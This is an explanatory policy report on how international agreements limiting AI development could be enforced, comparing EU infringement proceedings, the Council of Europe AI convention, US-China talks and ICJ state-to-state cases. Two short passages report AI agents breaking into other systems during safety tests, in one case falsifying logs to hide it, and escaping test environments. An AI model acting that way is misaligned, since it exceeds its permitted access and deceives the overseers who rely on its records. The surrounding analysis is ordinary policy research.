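# Enforcing international agreements on AI development without a supranational authority

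## What it takes to enforce an agreement on AI development

In an international agreement on AI development, states make promises about how companies and governments build artificial intelligence on their territory. They might limit the computing power that goes into a single model, for example, or require models to pass certain tests before release. If a state breaks the agreement, there is usually no international equivalent of the police and courts that enforce laws within a country. The best-known exception is the European Union, whose executive, the European Commission, can take a member state to court for breaking the common rules. Under most treaties, the other states must either respond to a violation themselves or let it go.

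*Enforcement* is what states or institutions do to stop, reverse or penalise a breach that they suspect or have found. *Verification* is gathering and checking evidence on whether a party keeps the rules. Enforcement depends on verification, but a state can be certain that its rival has cheated and still have no useful response.

### Four steps

Enforcement has four steps: noticing a possible breach, opening a case, deciding whether there was a breach, and penalizing the state responsible. They are worth distinguishing because a treaty can provide well for one and not at all for the next.

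In the EU, a *supranational authority* (a body above the states whose decisions bind them without their consent in each case) takes part in all four. The Commission is the *guardian* of the treaties, which means it is responsible for pursuing breaches. It finds them through its own investigations and through complaints, and it has full discretion over whether to open a case, known as an *infringement proceeding* (Cuyvers 2017, *Judicial Protection under EU Law*). The Court of Justice then decides the case. If the state ignores the judgment, the Commission can ask the Court for a fine, and the Court sets the amount (European Parliament, *Competences of the Court of Justice of the European Union*). The Commission's distinctive power is therefore not to judge or fine, but to open a case against a state without waiting for another state to complain.

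*State-initiated action* is enforcement that a state party starts itself. The state relies on its intelligence services, its companies or any inspections the treaty allows to detect a breach. To open a case in court, a government needs *standing*, the right to bring that particular case, and must be willing to start a dispute. A court or panel may decide the case if both sides have accepted its authority; otherwise the complaining state decides for itself whether there was a breach. The complaining state and friendly states usually have to impose any penalty themselves. They may cut off trade or use a *countermeasure*, an otherwise unlawful act that a state may take, within limits, to make another state end its breach.

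Treaties without a supranational authority can be enforced in many ways, and they can still have a court. *The Political Logic of Dispute Settlement* (Davis, 2015) describes a range from legal bodies that rule on compliance and authorise sanctions to peer pressure and negotiation.

Tallberg and Smith (2012), in *Dispute Settlement in World Politics*, argue that who brings a case matters even if a court decides it. They distinguish systems in which only states can sue a state for non-compliance from systems in which a supranational body holds some or all of that power, and they hold that the difference systematically affects how likely a negotiated settlement is and on what terms. The EU offers something close to a natural comparison because its treaties let both the Commission and member states sue a member state before the same court. Governments hardly ever sue each other. Cuyvers attributes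 this partly to the political repercussions, and regards the Commission's independent power to sue as very important for that reason. The comparison is imperfect because governments might sue more often if the Commission did not do it for them. But it does suggest that a right to sue can go unused for decades among states on good terms, and it is hard to see why rivals in a race for AI would find it easier to sue.

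In EU law, a "direct action" is any case that a party brings straight to the EU's courts, rather than a question that a national court refers to them. Cuyvers counts five kinds, including claims for damages, requests to annul an EU act, and infringement proceedings. The Commission's own cases against member states are therefore direct actions, although no state started them. State-initiated action is a different category that includes lawsuits by one state against another in any court, and sanctions that states impose without going to court, but nothing that the Commission starts.

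### What there would be to enforce

Agreements on AI development could regulate quite different things, and the four steps are not equally hard for each of them.

Most draft treaties that would cap AI training start from a *compute threshold*, a limit on the number of calculations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. The threshold is appealing because it is numerical. Suppose the limit is 10^25 FLOP and a data-centre chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, roughly the rate of an Nvidia H100 in practice. A training run at the limit then takes 10^25 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 290,000 chip-days. A developer would need 29 days to complete it with 10,000 such chips, or about three days with 100,000.

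The same rule can thus give other states a month to notice a forbidden run or only a few days, depending on how many chips the developer already owns. This is a reason to regulate chip stocks as well. Chips are physical objects that somebody made and sold, so other states can try to count them, and a state with few chips can't break a training limit quickly.

Limits on *research* are harder to police. A small team in an ordinary office could break a ban on, say, certain ways of using AI to improve AI, and much of the banned work would look like permitted work until someone read the code. But if research is left unrestricted, better methods get more capability out of the same amount of computation, so a fixed compute threshold restrains AI development less each year.

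*Testing duties* would oblige developers to examine a model for dangerous abilities before they release it. Noticing that a company ran no tests may be easy, but deciding whether its tests were serious is likely to be harder. The parties may also lack agreed definitions of basic terms, and a panel cannot rule on a breach involving a "frontier model" (the most capable kind of AI model) if the parties mean different things by it. Before the first US-China talks of 2026, the consultant Paul Triolo expected the two sides to try to agree on terms as basic as this one, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

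### Why AI is a hard case

Treaties bind states, but most AI developers are companies. A government can break an AI agreement by training a forbidden model itself, by ignoring a company that does, or by failing to detect it despite trying. Any agreement therefore also needs enforcement inside each country. In the United States, part of that enforcement is voluntary. In early December 2026, according to TNOnline's *EUA* (2026), a Brazilian report, six companies including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic set deadlines under a safety accord with the White House. By 31 December they are to form internal teams and hire outside auditors to monitor the safety of their models, and by 31 January 2027 they are to set minimum standards for their technical controls. The accord gives other states no rights. If such auditors found a breach of some future treaty, another government would learn of it only if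 Washington or the company chose to disclose it.

The number of states that matter is also very small. According to *Bessent*, an Epoch Times report (Frudd, 2026), President Donald Trump ranked the United States first and China second in AI, and suggested that no other country is close. When a state breaches a trade treaty with many members, the victim can hope for allies and the culprit risks losing many partners. With only two leaders, the state most able to punish a breach is also the competitor that the breach was meant to beat. The culprit can dismiss that competitor's accusations as self-interested, and sometimes will be right. Expelling the culprit doesn't help much either, because a two-party limit ends when one party is removed.

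Breaches can be hidden, because a data centre that trains a forbidden model may look much like one that serves ordinary customers when seen from outside. The developer itself may not know everything its models have done. VOA, the US broadcaster, cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to conceal this by falsifying logs. That incident gives inspectors a reason to doubt a company's records even when the company is honest.

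The last difficulty is that an advance may be irreversible. Infringement proceedings exist mainly to get EU law applied properly, with penalties as a fallback, and that makes sense where the state can still put things right: it changes the offending law, and the breach is over. A trained model is a file. Its owner can copy it in an afternoon, and its engineers keep what they learned from building it even if they delete every copy. Hence the worry about *breakout*, a secret or sudden advance past the agreed limits by one party. The *response window* is the time that the other parties have to act before a breakout gives a decisive lead. For enforcement to head off that lead, the four steps have to fit inside the window:

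time to notice + time to open a case + time to decide + time for the cost to bite < response window

Nobody knows how long the window would be, and it may differ between kinds of advance. A breach that yields a slightly better model might leave years to respond. But the inequality shows a weakness of a court-centred design: if a ruling takes two years, detecting the breach quickly hardly helps. A late penalty can still deter if the culprit expects that others will still be able to punish it, so deterrence depends as much on what governments believe as on the technology. According to Frudd, Trump told reporters in November 2026, "But whoever wins SI wins," using his administration's term for AI, "super intelligence". A leader who believes that has little reason to fear a fine imposed after the race is over.

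### The Council of Europe's convention

The literature review *International AI Institutions* collects forty-nine proposals for AI institutions and sorts them into seven models, from scientific panels to joint research projects. Only one of the seven covers enforcement of standards or restrictions. The review also notes that states increasingly prefer extending existing institutions to founding new ones, and that US policy has moved towards non-binding agreements. The agreements governments have concluded fit that description fairly well.

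The only binding treaty comes from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation that is separate from the EU and has a wider membership. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024 and had 21 signatures two years later, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026). The signatories are the EU and twenty states, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026) and was still the only party in late October 2026, according to the Dutch government's treaty register (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*).

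The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, and enters into force three months or slightly more after the fifth. Only the EU has ratified so far, and because it is not a member state of the Council, three of the four missing ratifications must come from states that are. *Anchoring Global AI Governance*, a December 2025 policy brief by Wade Hoxtell for the Berlin think tank GPPi, judges US ratification under Trump highly unlikely. China took no part in the negotiations and could join only after the treaty enters into force, by invitation and with the consent of every existing party.

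The convention's scope is a bigger limitation for governing AI development. Article 3 lets a party exempt activities that protect its national security, and it excludes national defence altogether (Council of Europe, 2024). It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Even if every state ratified it, the convention would in most cases not cover a secret training run above some compute threshold.

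Each party declares how it will meet its obligations for private companies, and the declarations in the register already diverge. Norway will apply the convention's principles to private actors, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine promises "other appropriate measures".

Of the four steps, noticing a breach depends on the parties' own reports, due within two years of joining and periodically after that, and on domestic oversight bodies that each party sets up for itself. No one has the power to open a case. The parties will meet in a Conference, which the Secretary General, a majority of the parties or the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers can summon, but a single aggrieved state cannot. The Conference does not make binding decisions. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) describes its recommendations as a joint expression of opinion, which parties should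 take into account in good faith, and leaves any procedure for settling a dispute to the agreement of the states concerned. There is no penalty for breaching the agreement itself, although the Conference may restrict the participation of a state that has lost its membership of the Council of Europe over a serious violation of that organisation's statute.

Some of this could change when the Conference adopts rules for the follow-up system, which it must do within a year of entry into force. The rules require consensus, so one party's sustained objection can block a stricter version. GPPi sees the lack of a compliance procedure as a serious gap and expects practice to drift from commitments unless the Conference gets credible means of checking. Its brief also concedes that tough scrutiny may deter new members. Ævarsdóttir, who reported on the draft for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary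 Assembly, was more hopeful. Her committee expected reporting, peer pressure and generous interpretation by the Conference to bring progress over time. Relying on gradual progress may be reasonable for a human-rights treaty, where slow improvement still helps, but it is much less reasonable for a limit that one party could far exceed within a month.

The EU is currently the convention's only party. Its members apply EU rules among themselves, and the European Commission can take them to court over the AI Act, as over any other EU law. No body will have that power between the EU and the next state to ratify the convention.

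### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two states that matter most, have their own arrangements on AI, all weaker than a treaty. They first held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*, the Geneva channel did not survive the change of US administration, which is relevant to judging its successor.

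That successor dates from September 2026. After a summit between Trump and Xi, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a bilateral channel for AI incidents, which some have compared to the red telephone of the Cold War. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that nobody had made clear which incidents would warrant using the channel. By mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring their major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then to agree on a threshold for telling the other side. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking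 into computer systems in either country.

If it works, the US-China channel will help governments notice problems, but only those that a government is willing to disclose about itself. It is suited to accidents, since a state that deliberately trained a forbidden model would not report it, and there is currently no agreed limit on training. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the aim was to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. That exchange might eventually supply the shared standards needed for a duty to test models, but it would not create the duty itself.

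Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. VOA found that no written statement from the talks contains this. China's account is vaguer. Its state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi called for the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". The Chinese foreign ministry's summary mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to the Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* from Centrum.cz. Washington has not explained whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or could approve a whole operation at once, a question raised in the same report. Neither government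 has published any arrangement for checking compliance. Even an honest judge with full access to both armies would struggle to decide whether either side had complied, because there is no text to apply.

More may follow. Trump has spoken of "joint guardrails" and of working with Xi on reasonable regulation. But VOA reported that at the Shenzhen summit he also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", and a supranational authority over American laboratories would surely count. Any limits the two countries agree on in the near future would almost certainly depend on what each is prepared to do when the other breaks them. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. The two presidents expect to meet again this year, at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

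## Infringement proceedings brought by a supranational guardian

The European Commission has more experience than any other body of pursuing states for breaking common rules, having opened 9,051 infringement cases between 2012 and 2023. The procedure consists mostly of letters. Few cases reach a court, and very few end in a fine. Much of what makes governments comply lies outside the procedure, which is a problem for anyone hoping to copy it for AI.

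### From complaint to fine

The Commission's leads include complaints from citizens, companies and campaign groups, and petitions forwarded by the European Parliament, but the largest source of cases is missed deadlines. Much EU law takes the form of *directives*, which each state must write into its national law by a deadline. The state must then notify the Commission, and if the deadline passes without a notification, the Commission opens a case more or less automatically. Missed deadlines of this kind produced 5,902 of the 9,051 cases, or 65%, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Enforcing EU law* (2024). To detect these breaches, the Commission has to do little more than check whether each notification arrived on time. An AI agreement could contain similar duties, such as declaring all large data centres by a certain date, but checking for missed deadlines would not reveal a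 hidden training run.

Most complaints do not lead to a case. The Commission registered 42,954 complaints from 2012 to 2023 and pursued 4,621 in the same years. The share it pursued fell from 26.6% in 2012 to 5.4% in 2023.

Before starting formal proceedings, the Commission may raise the matter privately with the government. It created a procedure for this, EU Pilot, in 2008 and used it systematically until 2017. Since then, the Commission has used EU Pilot only where it expects a dialogue to be useful. About 74% of these dialogues ended with the state complying, but they are slow. Those that closed in 2023 had lasted 28.4 months on average, against a target of nine, partly because the Commission cleared out many old files that year. Governments took about nine weeks to answer a question, and the Commission then took 64 weeks to assess the answer.

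The formal procedure follows Article 258 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). According to the European Commission's *Infringement procedure*, the Commission first sends the member state a *letter of formal notice* asking for an explanation, usually within two months. If the Commission is not satisfied with the answer, it sends a *reasoned opinion* explaining why it considers the state in breach and demanding compliance, again usually within two months. If the state still does not comply, the Commission can refer the case to the Court of Justice. Article 259 covers suits between member states, which are rare.

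Figures from the European Court of Auditors show where cases ended, for those that both opened and closed between 2012 and 2023:

| Last stage reached | Cases closed | Years to closure |
|---|---|---|
| Letter of formal notice | 5,645 | 1.2 |
| Reasoned opinion | 1,743 | 2.3 |
| First referral to the Court | 165 | 2.5 |
| First judgment | 87 | 4.7 |
| New letter after the judgment | 13 | 6 |

Only 3.5% of the closed cases reached a referral. The true figures are probably somewhat worse than those in the table, because 1,398 cases were still open at the end of 2023 and these likely include the slowest.

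If the state does not comply with the judgment, the Commission can bring a second case under Article 260 to seek financial sanctions. These can be a lump sum for the time already lost and a penalty that grows with each day or half-year until the state complies. Where a state has failed to notify its measures under a directive, the Commission can ask for money in the first case. The Commission aims to decide on a second referral within 18 months of the first judgment, but it took 42.8 months on average for the cases it dealt with in 2023. The clear-out of old files again inflated this average.

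The Commission uses a formula to work out the daily penalty that it proposes:

daily penalty = flat rate × severity (1 to 20) × duration (1 to 3) × *n*

The factor *n* stands for the state's ability to pay, which the Commission derives from its GDP and population. Belgium had until 1 January 2016 to adopt a directive on cutting the cost of broadband networks. When the Commission decided to refer the case to the Court in July 2017, the flat rate was €680 and Belgium's *n* was 4.96. The Commission rated severity at 9 and duration at 1.8, so the proposed penalty was 680 × 9 × 1.8 × 4.96, or about €54,639 a day. Belgium then passed more of the missing law, and the Commission lowered the severity to 1 and its proposal to €6,071 a day. In July 2019 the Court imposed €5,000 a day. Although nobody had to investigate whether there had been a breach, Belgium complied almost four years late, 106 days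 after the judgment, and paid €643,530, including interest.

The case over Italy's illegal landfills went through both rounds. The Commission took Italy to court in 2005 and won, then sued again in 2013 because Italy had not complied with the judgment. In December 2014 the Court ordered Italy to pay a lump sum of €40 million and a penalty every half-year, starting at €42.8 million. By the end of 2023, eighteen years after the first lawsuit, Italy had paid €261.8 million and still had not finished the cleanup, so the case remained open. Nine years of penalties at the initial rate would have come to about €770 million, so Italy had presumably reduced the penalty by cleaning up many of the sites.

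### Why governments comply

The Court had imposed financial sanctions in 47 cases by the end of 2023, more than thirty years after the Maastricht Treaty introduced them. In 31 of these the state eventually complied, on average 1.3 years after the sanction, and the states concerned paid €258.9 million in total. In the other 16, states had paid €1,406.8 million, about 84% of all the money paid, and were still in breach. In 13 of those 16, the state had been paying for more than three years. The Commission says this is because these rulings cover many separate breaches, some of which require new infrastructure. Sewage works, for example, take years to build whatever the fine, so the explanation is reasonable, though incomplete.

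Fines for breaching EU law are small compared with what compliance can cost. An estimate in the European Parliament's *Monitoring the application of European Union law in 2023, 2024 and 2025* (2026) puts the cost of fully implementing EU environmental law at €122 billion a year, while sanctions across all policy areas since 1992 had cost states less than €1.7 billion in total. The comparison is rough, since the estimate includes gaps that the Commission has never taken to court. The same estimate puts the cost of not implementing the law higher, at €180 billion a year, but much of that falls on the public rather than on the ministries that would have to pay for compliance. A government that looked only at its own budget would therefore often do better to pay the fine than to comply. Most governments comply long before they face a fine, so something other than the fines must explain why they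 do.

The EU's infringement procedure rests partly on compulsory jurisdiction. By joining the EU, a state accepts in advance that the Commission may sue it and that the Court will decide. It can't veto a case or refuse to recognise the judges once it expects to lose. *What Happened to Centralised Enforcement?* (Hofmann, 2026) calls the system that the EU's founders set up unique in international law. Compulsory jurisdiction also affects how governments read the early letters, because they know that the Commission can go on to the next step without anyone's permission. The Commission told the auditors that an imminent referral with a request for sanctions speeds up compliance.

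National courts matter at least as much as infringement proceedings. Since the mid-1960s, the Court of Justice has held that EU law takes precedence over national law and that people can rely on it directly in national courts. A company that loses money because a government has ignored a directive may therefore be able to sue that government in a national court, and the judge can ask the Court of Justice what the EU rule means. The Court of Justice now gives several hundred judgments a year on such questions, far more than in infringement cases. Defying its own courts is a more serious step for a government than displeasing the European Commission, because its civil servants and police are used to obeying those courts.

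*Putting the citizen at the centre of EU enforcement* (Drake and Bosangit, 2025) lists high costs, long proceedings and complicated legislation among the obstacles to using this second channel. Drake and Bosangit's study of air passengers during the COVID-19 pandemic found that few people knew their rights or how to enforce them. The channel also depends on national judges who are willing to apply EU law, and the European Parliament noted with concern that constitutional and supreme courts in some member states have been undermining the precedence of EU law.

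The EU can also withhold money. Under its rule-of-law conditionality mechanism, it can hold back funds from a state whose breaches of the rule of law threaten the EU budget. Other funds are conditional from the start. According to the European Parliament, by the end of 2023 seven states had received no payments for meeting targets under the EU's main post-pandemic recovery fund because their governments had missed agreed milestones. Withholding has a practical advantage over a fine because the EU already holds the money and the state has to act to get it. It works better on governments that receive a lot from the common budget than on the rich ones that pay for it.

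Finally, membership brings benefits unrelated to the rule in dispute. A government that ignores a judgment on landfills still wants its exporters to sell freely across the EU, wants other governments to obey judgments in its favour, and will need their votes on the next law. It can't withdraw from the landfill rules alone; it would have to leave the EU, which only the United Kingdom has done. It's difficult to say how much each of these supports contributes, since they have always operated together. That is a problem for designers of other treaties, who would usually have only one or two of them.

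### The fall in cases since 2004

Between 1978 and 2004, the number of infringement cases the Commission opened each year rose from 95 to 1,952, and its annual referrals to the Court rose from 15 to 259. Both numbers then fell sharply, even though the EU was gaining members. Kelemen and Pavone (2022) calculate in *Where Have the Guardians Gone?* that new cases fell by 67% and referrals by 87% between 2004 and 2018. Hofmann's data, which run to November 2024, show roughly 1,200 referrals under the 2004–2009 Commission and about 230 under the 2019–2024 Commission. The number of infringement judgments is back to levels last seen in the 1980s, when the EU had fewer than half as many members and far fewer laws.

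The decline seems to have stopped, though at a low level. In 2025 the Commission opened 552 cases, closed 554 and referred 71 to the Court, 20 of them with a request for fines (Bonini, *In 2025, the EU launched 552 infringement procedures and referred 71 cases*, 2026). That is about twice the 34 referrals made in 2016, but only about a quarter of the 2004 figure. Infringement cases are now a small part of the Court's work. Direct actions of every kind, including infringement cases, made up 53 of its 920 new cases in 2024 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the Court of Justice*, 2025).

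Kelemen and Pavone argue that the Commission held back on purpose. The Commission has the exclusive right to propose EU legislation, but its proposals need national governments' support to pass. In the mid-2000s that support was weakening. The Commission's leaders came to fear that suing governments would lose them votes for new laws, so they restrained the officials who handled infringements. Kelemen and Pavone call this *forbearance*, a term they take from Alisha Holland's work on domestic politics, where it means deliberately not enforcing a law despite having the means to. Politicians who go easy on street vendors want the vendors to know, so the public finds out too. The Commission had to please only a couple of dozen governments, so it could hold back in private.

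Their evidence combines infringement statistics with two dozen interviews with EU officials. On their account, the Commission's leadership imposed the EU Pilot dialogue procedure against overwhelming opposition from its own civil servants, who complained that it hampered enforcement and exposed it to political interference.

In its reply to the auditors, *Enforcing EU law* (2024), the European Commission defends dialogue as "often the most effective way to achieve compliance with EU law". Since 2017 it has also had an explicit policy of concentrating on the most serious breaches. Early dialogue succeeded in 76% of cases in 2025, and 95% of the infringement cases that the Commission closed in 2023 ended at an early stage, according to DevelopmentAid's *Commission enforcement of EU law in 2023 brings benefits to people and businesses*. The Commission argues that citizens benefit from a law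 sooner if nobody has to litigate first.

That is plausible for a government that has made an honest mistake or is short of staff. But an enforcer that closes cases on easy terms would also settle a high share of them early, and the percentages alone aren't enough to tell the two apart. The Commission's defence is weak on speed, because its informal dialogues had been lasting more than two years. It also rejected the auditors' recommendation to publish how often it meets its own time targets, arguing that this could put speed before thoroughness. As for priorities, Kelemen and Pavone found little evidence that the Commission had given up many small cases to pursue a few big ones.

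Hofmann offers a more innocent explanation for part of the fall. The EU has been adopting fewer directives, so states have fewer deadlines to miss. Across Commission terms, the number of new legislative directives accounts for about 75% of the variation in referrals, or 65% excluding the near-automatic cases over missing notifications. This is a useful corrective, but the legislative data cover only eight Commission terms, and any two things that rose until about 2004 and then fell would correlate well over so few points. Kelemen and Pavone found no such relationship when they also took into account how many states had to apply each new law. Hofmann also points out that a shortage of directives cannot explain why the Commission has almost stopped bringing cases over the EU treaties themselves.

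Hofmann's figures also pose a problem for the forbearance theory. Kelemen and Pavone say that the retreat covered all member states, as one would expect if the Commission wanted to keep the support of them all. Hofmann finds that, excluding cases about missing notifications, almost the entire drop was in cases against the fifteen states that were members before 2004. Referrals of Italy fell from 92 in the 2004–2009 term to 10 in the 2019–2024 term, while the total for the newer members hardly changed.

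Both explanations are probably partly true. For the design of an AI agreement, it may be enough to know that the Commission was free to hold back. The Court has confirmed that nobody can compel it to bring a case, even over an obvious breach, and Hofmann cites a series of studies that found its choices were politically calculated. One found that the Commission is less likely to act when the government concerned strongly disagrees with the policy, and another that it delays cases when it expects that government to lose an election. In April 2026 the European Parliament, which cannot open the cases itself, expressed strong concern about the Commission's "reluctance" to go to court. It also regretted that the Commission had published no annual monitoring report for 2024, the first gap in over forty years.

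One remedy would be to separate the two jobs, so that the body that pursues breaches doesn't need the votes of the offending members for something else. That would remove the bargain that Kelemen and Pavone describe, but the guardian would still depend on its members for money, staff and access to information.

### The Commission's powers over AI companies

The Commission also enforces part of the EU's AI Act, but it does so under a separate power that it uses against companies, whereas it brings infringement cases against governments.

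Under the AI Act, national authorities supervise most AI systems, but only the Commission, through its AI Office, enforces the rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). Companies whose models pose "systemic risks", for example to public security, have extra duties, including evaluating the models and assessing their risks.

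Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models itself, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month into OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. It is disputed whether the Act covers such tests. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think an exemption for research excludes them.

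These powers bind companies, not states. If the Commission fined OpenAI, the US government would have no new obligation and would not have broken any promise. The Act applies to models that companies place on the EU market, so a laboratory that builds a model for its own government and never offers it in Europe has little to fear from losing access to that market. Within those limits, the Commission can act against an American company without asking the US government, which it could not do through an infringement proceeding.

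The two powers do overlap where a member state neglects its own duties under the Act. States had to name their national authorities and contact points by 2 August 2025. By March 2026, according to Marcelin, the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27. The Commission can send a letter of formal notice to a state that misses such a deadline.

### What an agreement with the United States and China would lack

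Suppose that the United States and China signed an agreement to limit AI training and set up a guardian modelled on the European Commission. The first thing missing would be compulsory jurisdiction. In principle it is the easiest to supply, because the two governments need only consent to it. But they would have to let foreign judges rule on a technology they regard as strategically decisive, before knowing what the cases would be. Trump's stated opposition to "globalist regulation" makes that very unlikely for now.

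An AI treaty could not easily rely on national courts for enforcement. American courts do rule against their own government, but they could enforce the treaty at the request of private parties only if the treaty or Congress gave those parties a right to sue, and much of the evidence might be secret. Chinese courts operate under the leadership of the Communist Party and could hardly order it to stop a strategic programme. Enforcement through national courts would therefore restrain the United States much more than China, as would relying on complaints from employees, journalists and campaigners. Washington might well see that as a reason to refuse a clause providing for such enforcement.

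An AI agreement would have no common budget from which a guardian could withhold payments. The parties could agree on fines, but a penalty like Italy's, €261.8 million over nine years, is trivial next to what the leading AI companies spend on data centres, and a great power could refuse to pay a fine large enough to matter. The agreement would also lack anything like the wider benefits of EU membership. The United States and China have a great deal of trade to lose, but that trade lies outside the agreement, and a guardian could not suspend it. One of the two governments would have to do so, and enforcement would again depend on action initiated by states.

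The political pressures that Kelemen and Pavone describe would also be stronger. A guardian with 27 members can offend one and keep the support of the other 26, but if only two members mattered, every serious case would antagonise one of the two governments on which the guardian's existence depends. It would have strong reasons to look for harmless cases, or to treat a serious one as a misunderstanding.

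The procedure is also too slow for a breakout. Even the EU cases that ended at the first letter took 1.2 years, far longer than a forbidden training run might take. An AI treaty could avoid some of this delay by setting deadlines in days. The Court of Justice can order interim measures before it decides a case, though it received only six applications for them in 2024. But a daily penalty would be of little use once a model had been trained, since a state cannot undo the training as it can change a law.

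The sequence of letters is the most attractive part of the EU procedure to borrow, because it takes little effort to run and three-quarters of cases end at the first letter. A treaty without a court could still require a state to answer a formal accusation by a fixed date. It would probably settle a smaller share of cases than the EU does, because most EU cases concern missing notifications, which few governments have strong reasons to withhold, and every government that receives a letter knows the case can go to court. Letters might still work fairly well for reporting duties, such as an annual declaration of chip stocks, but they would do little to stop a government that had decided to cheat.

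## Cases that states bring against each other

If no independent body can bring cases under an agreement, a government that wants a court to rule on a breach must bring the case itself. States do this more often than the EU's experience suggests. They have taken more than 600 trade disputes to the World Trade Organization (WTO) since 1995. In November 2026 The Gambia, a small West African country, won a genocide case against Myanmar at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' court for disputes between states. States can therefore get a ruling even against a hostile government, but getting it in time and making the loser obey are harder.

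### Consent

No international court can hear a case against a state that has not agreed to be sued. Two states can agree to submit an existing dispute to a court, but a government that expects to lose has little reason to do so. A state can also declare in advance that it accepts the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. The court's *Declarations recognizing the jurisdiction of the Court as compulsory* (2022) describes how this works. A state that makes the declaration may sue any other state that has accepted the same obligation, and must appear in court if one of them sues it. Finally, a state can join a treaty with a clause that names a court for disputes about that treaty.

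An AI agreement would need a clause giving the ICJ jurisdiction over disputes, because neither of the two leading AI powers accepts the court's jurisdiction in general. The United States withdrew its acceptance in the mid-1980s, after Nicaragua sued it over its support for the Contra rebels, and the People's Republic of China has never made a declaration accepting it. The UN Treaty Collection also lists Bolivia, Brazil, Colombia and El Salvador among the states whose acceptances have ended or expired.

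A state can also join a treaty but opt out of its dispute clause by making a reservation. Article IX of the Genocide Convention lets any party to a dispute about the convention bring the case to the ICJ, but the United States and China both joined with reservations to that article, so neither can be sued under it without its consent. The drafters of an AI treaty could forbid such reservations, but a state that would have made one might then refuse to join.

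### The Gambia's case against Myanmar

Even where a court has jurisdiction, the state that sues needs standing. This is usually easy to show because the state or its citizens have suffered some harm. The Gambia had suffered none when it sued Myanmar over the alleged genocide of the Rohingya minority. It has no border with Myanmar, and the victims were not its nationals. According to Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026), no country without a direct connection to the alleged crimes had previously used its membership of the Genocide Convention to bring a case before the ICJ.

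Myanmar argued that only a state harmed by the breach could sue. It said the natural claimant was Bangladesh, to which more than 700,000 people had fled. But Bangladesh could not sue because of its own reservation to Article IX, and Myanmar argued that this ruled out every other state as well.

The International Court of Justice (2022) rejected this by fifteen votes to one. It reasoned that all parties to the convention have a common interest in preventing genocide, so each party owes its duties to all the others. Lawyers call these obligations *erga omnes partes*, "towards all the parties". Any party may therefore sue over a breach without showing a special interest of its own. The Court added that if a special interest were necessary, nobody could sue in many situations, since the victims of genocide are often citizens of the state that commits it. The Chinese judge, Xue Hanqin, was the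 only dissenter on this point.

Myanmar also claimed that there was no dispute for the Court to settle, because it had never replied to The Gambia's diplomatic note of October 2019. The judges inferred Myanmar's opposition from its silence, because it already knew of the accusations from UN reports and they were serious enough to call for an answer.

The ruling on standing matters for AI because a forbidden training run raises a risk for everyone but might injure nobody in particular on the day it happens. If only a specially injured state could sue, nobody might be able to challenge such a breach until it was too late for a lawsuit to help. Open standing would also let a country such as Brazil or Kenya bring the case, which the accused would find harder to dismiss as a rival's manoeuvre. This only works if that country is a party to the agreement, so an agreement between just the United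 States and China would give nobody else the right to sue.

Judges might not read an AI treaty in the same way. The ICJ relied on its 1951 opinion that parties to the Genocide Convention have no interests of their own in it, and that there is no balance of rights and duties between them. A limit on AI training would be partly a humanitarian measure and partly a strategic bargain, in which each side holds back because the other does. This difference might not hurt the plaintiff's case, because the International Law Commission, the UN body that drew up the standard rules on state responsibility, gives disarmament treaties as an example of agreements where a breach by one party injures every other party. The drafters can also settle the question in the treaty itself by stating that any party may bring a case over any breach.

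The rest of the case is less encouraging. It took seven years, from The Gambia's filing on 11 November 2019 to the final judgment on 19 November 2026. That pace is not unusual. South Africa sued Israel under the same convention in December 2023, and the last written submission is not due until May 2029, according to the Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026). The Court can issue provisional orders faster. It took ten weeks to order Myanmar to prevent genocidal acts and preserve the evidence, but Myanmar failed to preserve the evidence.

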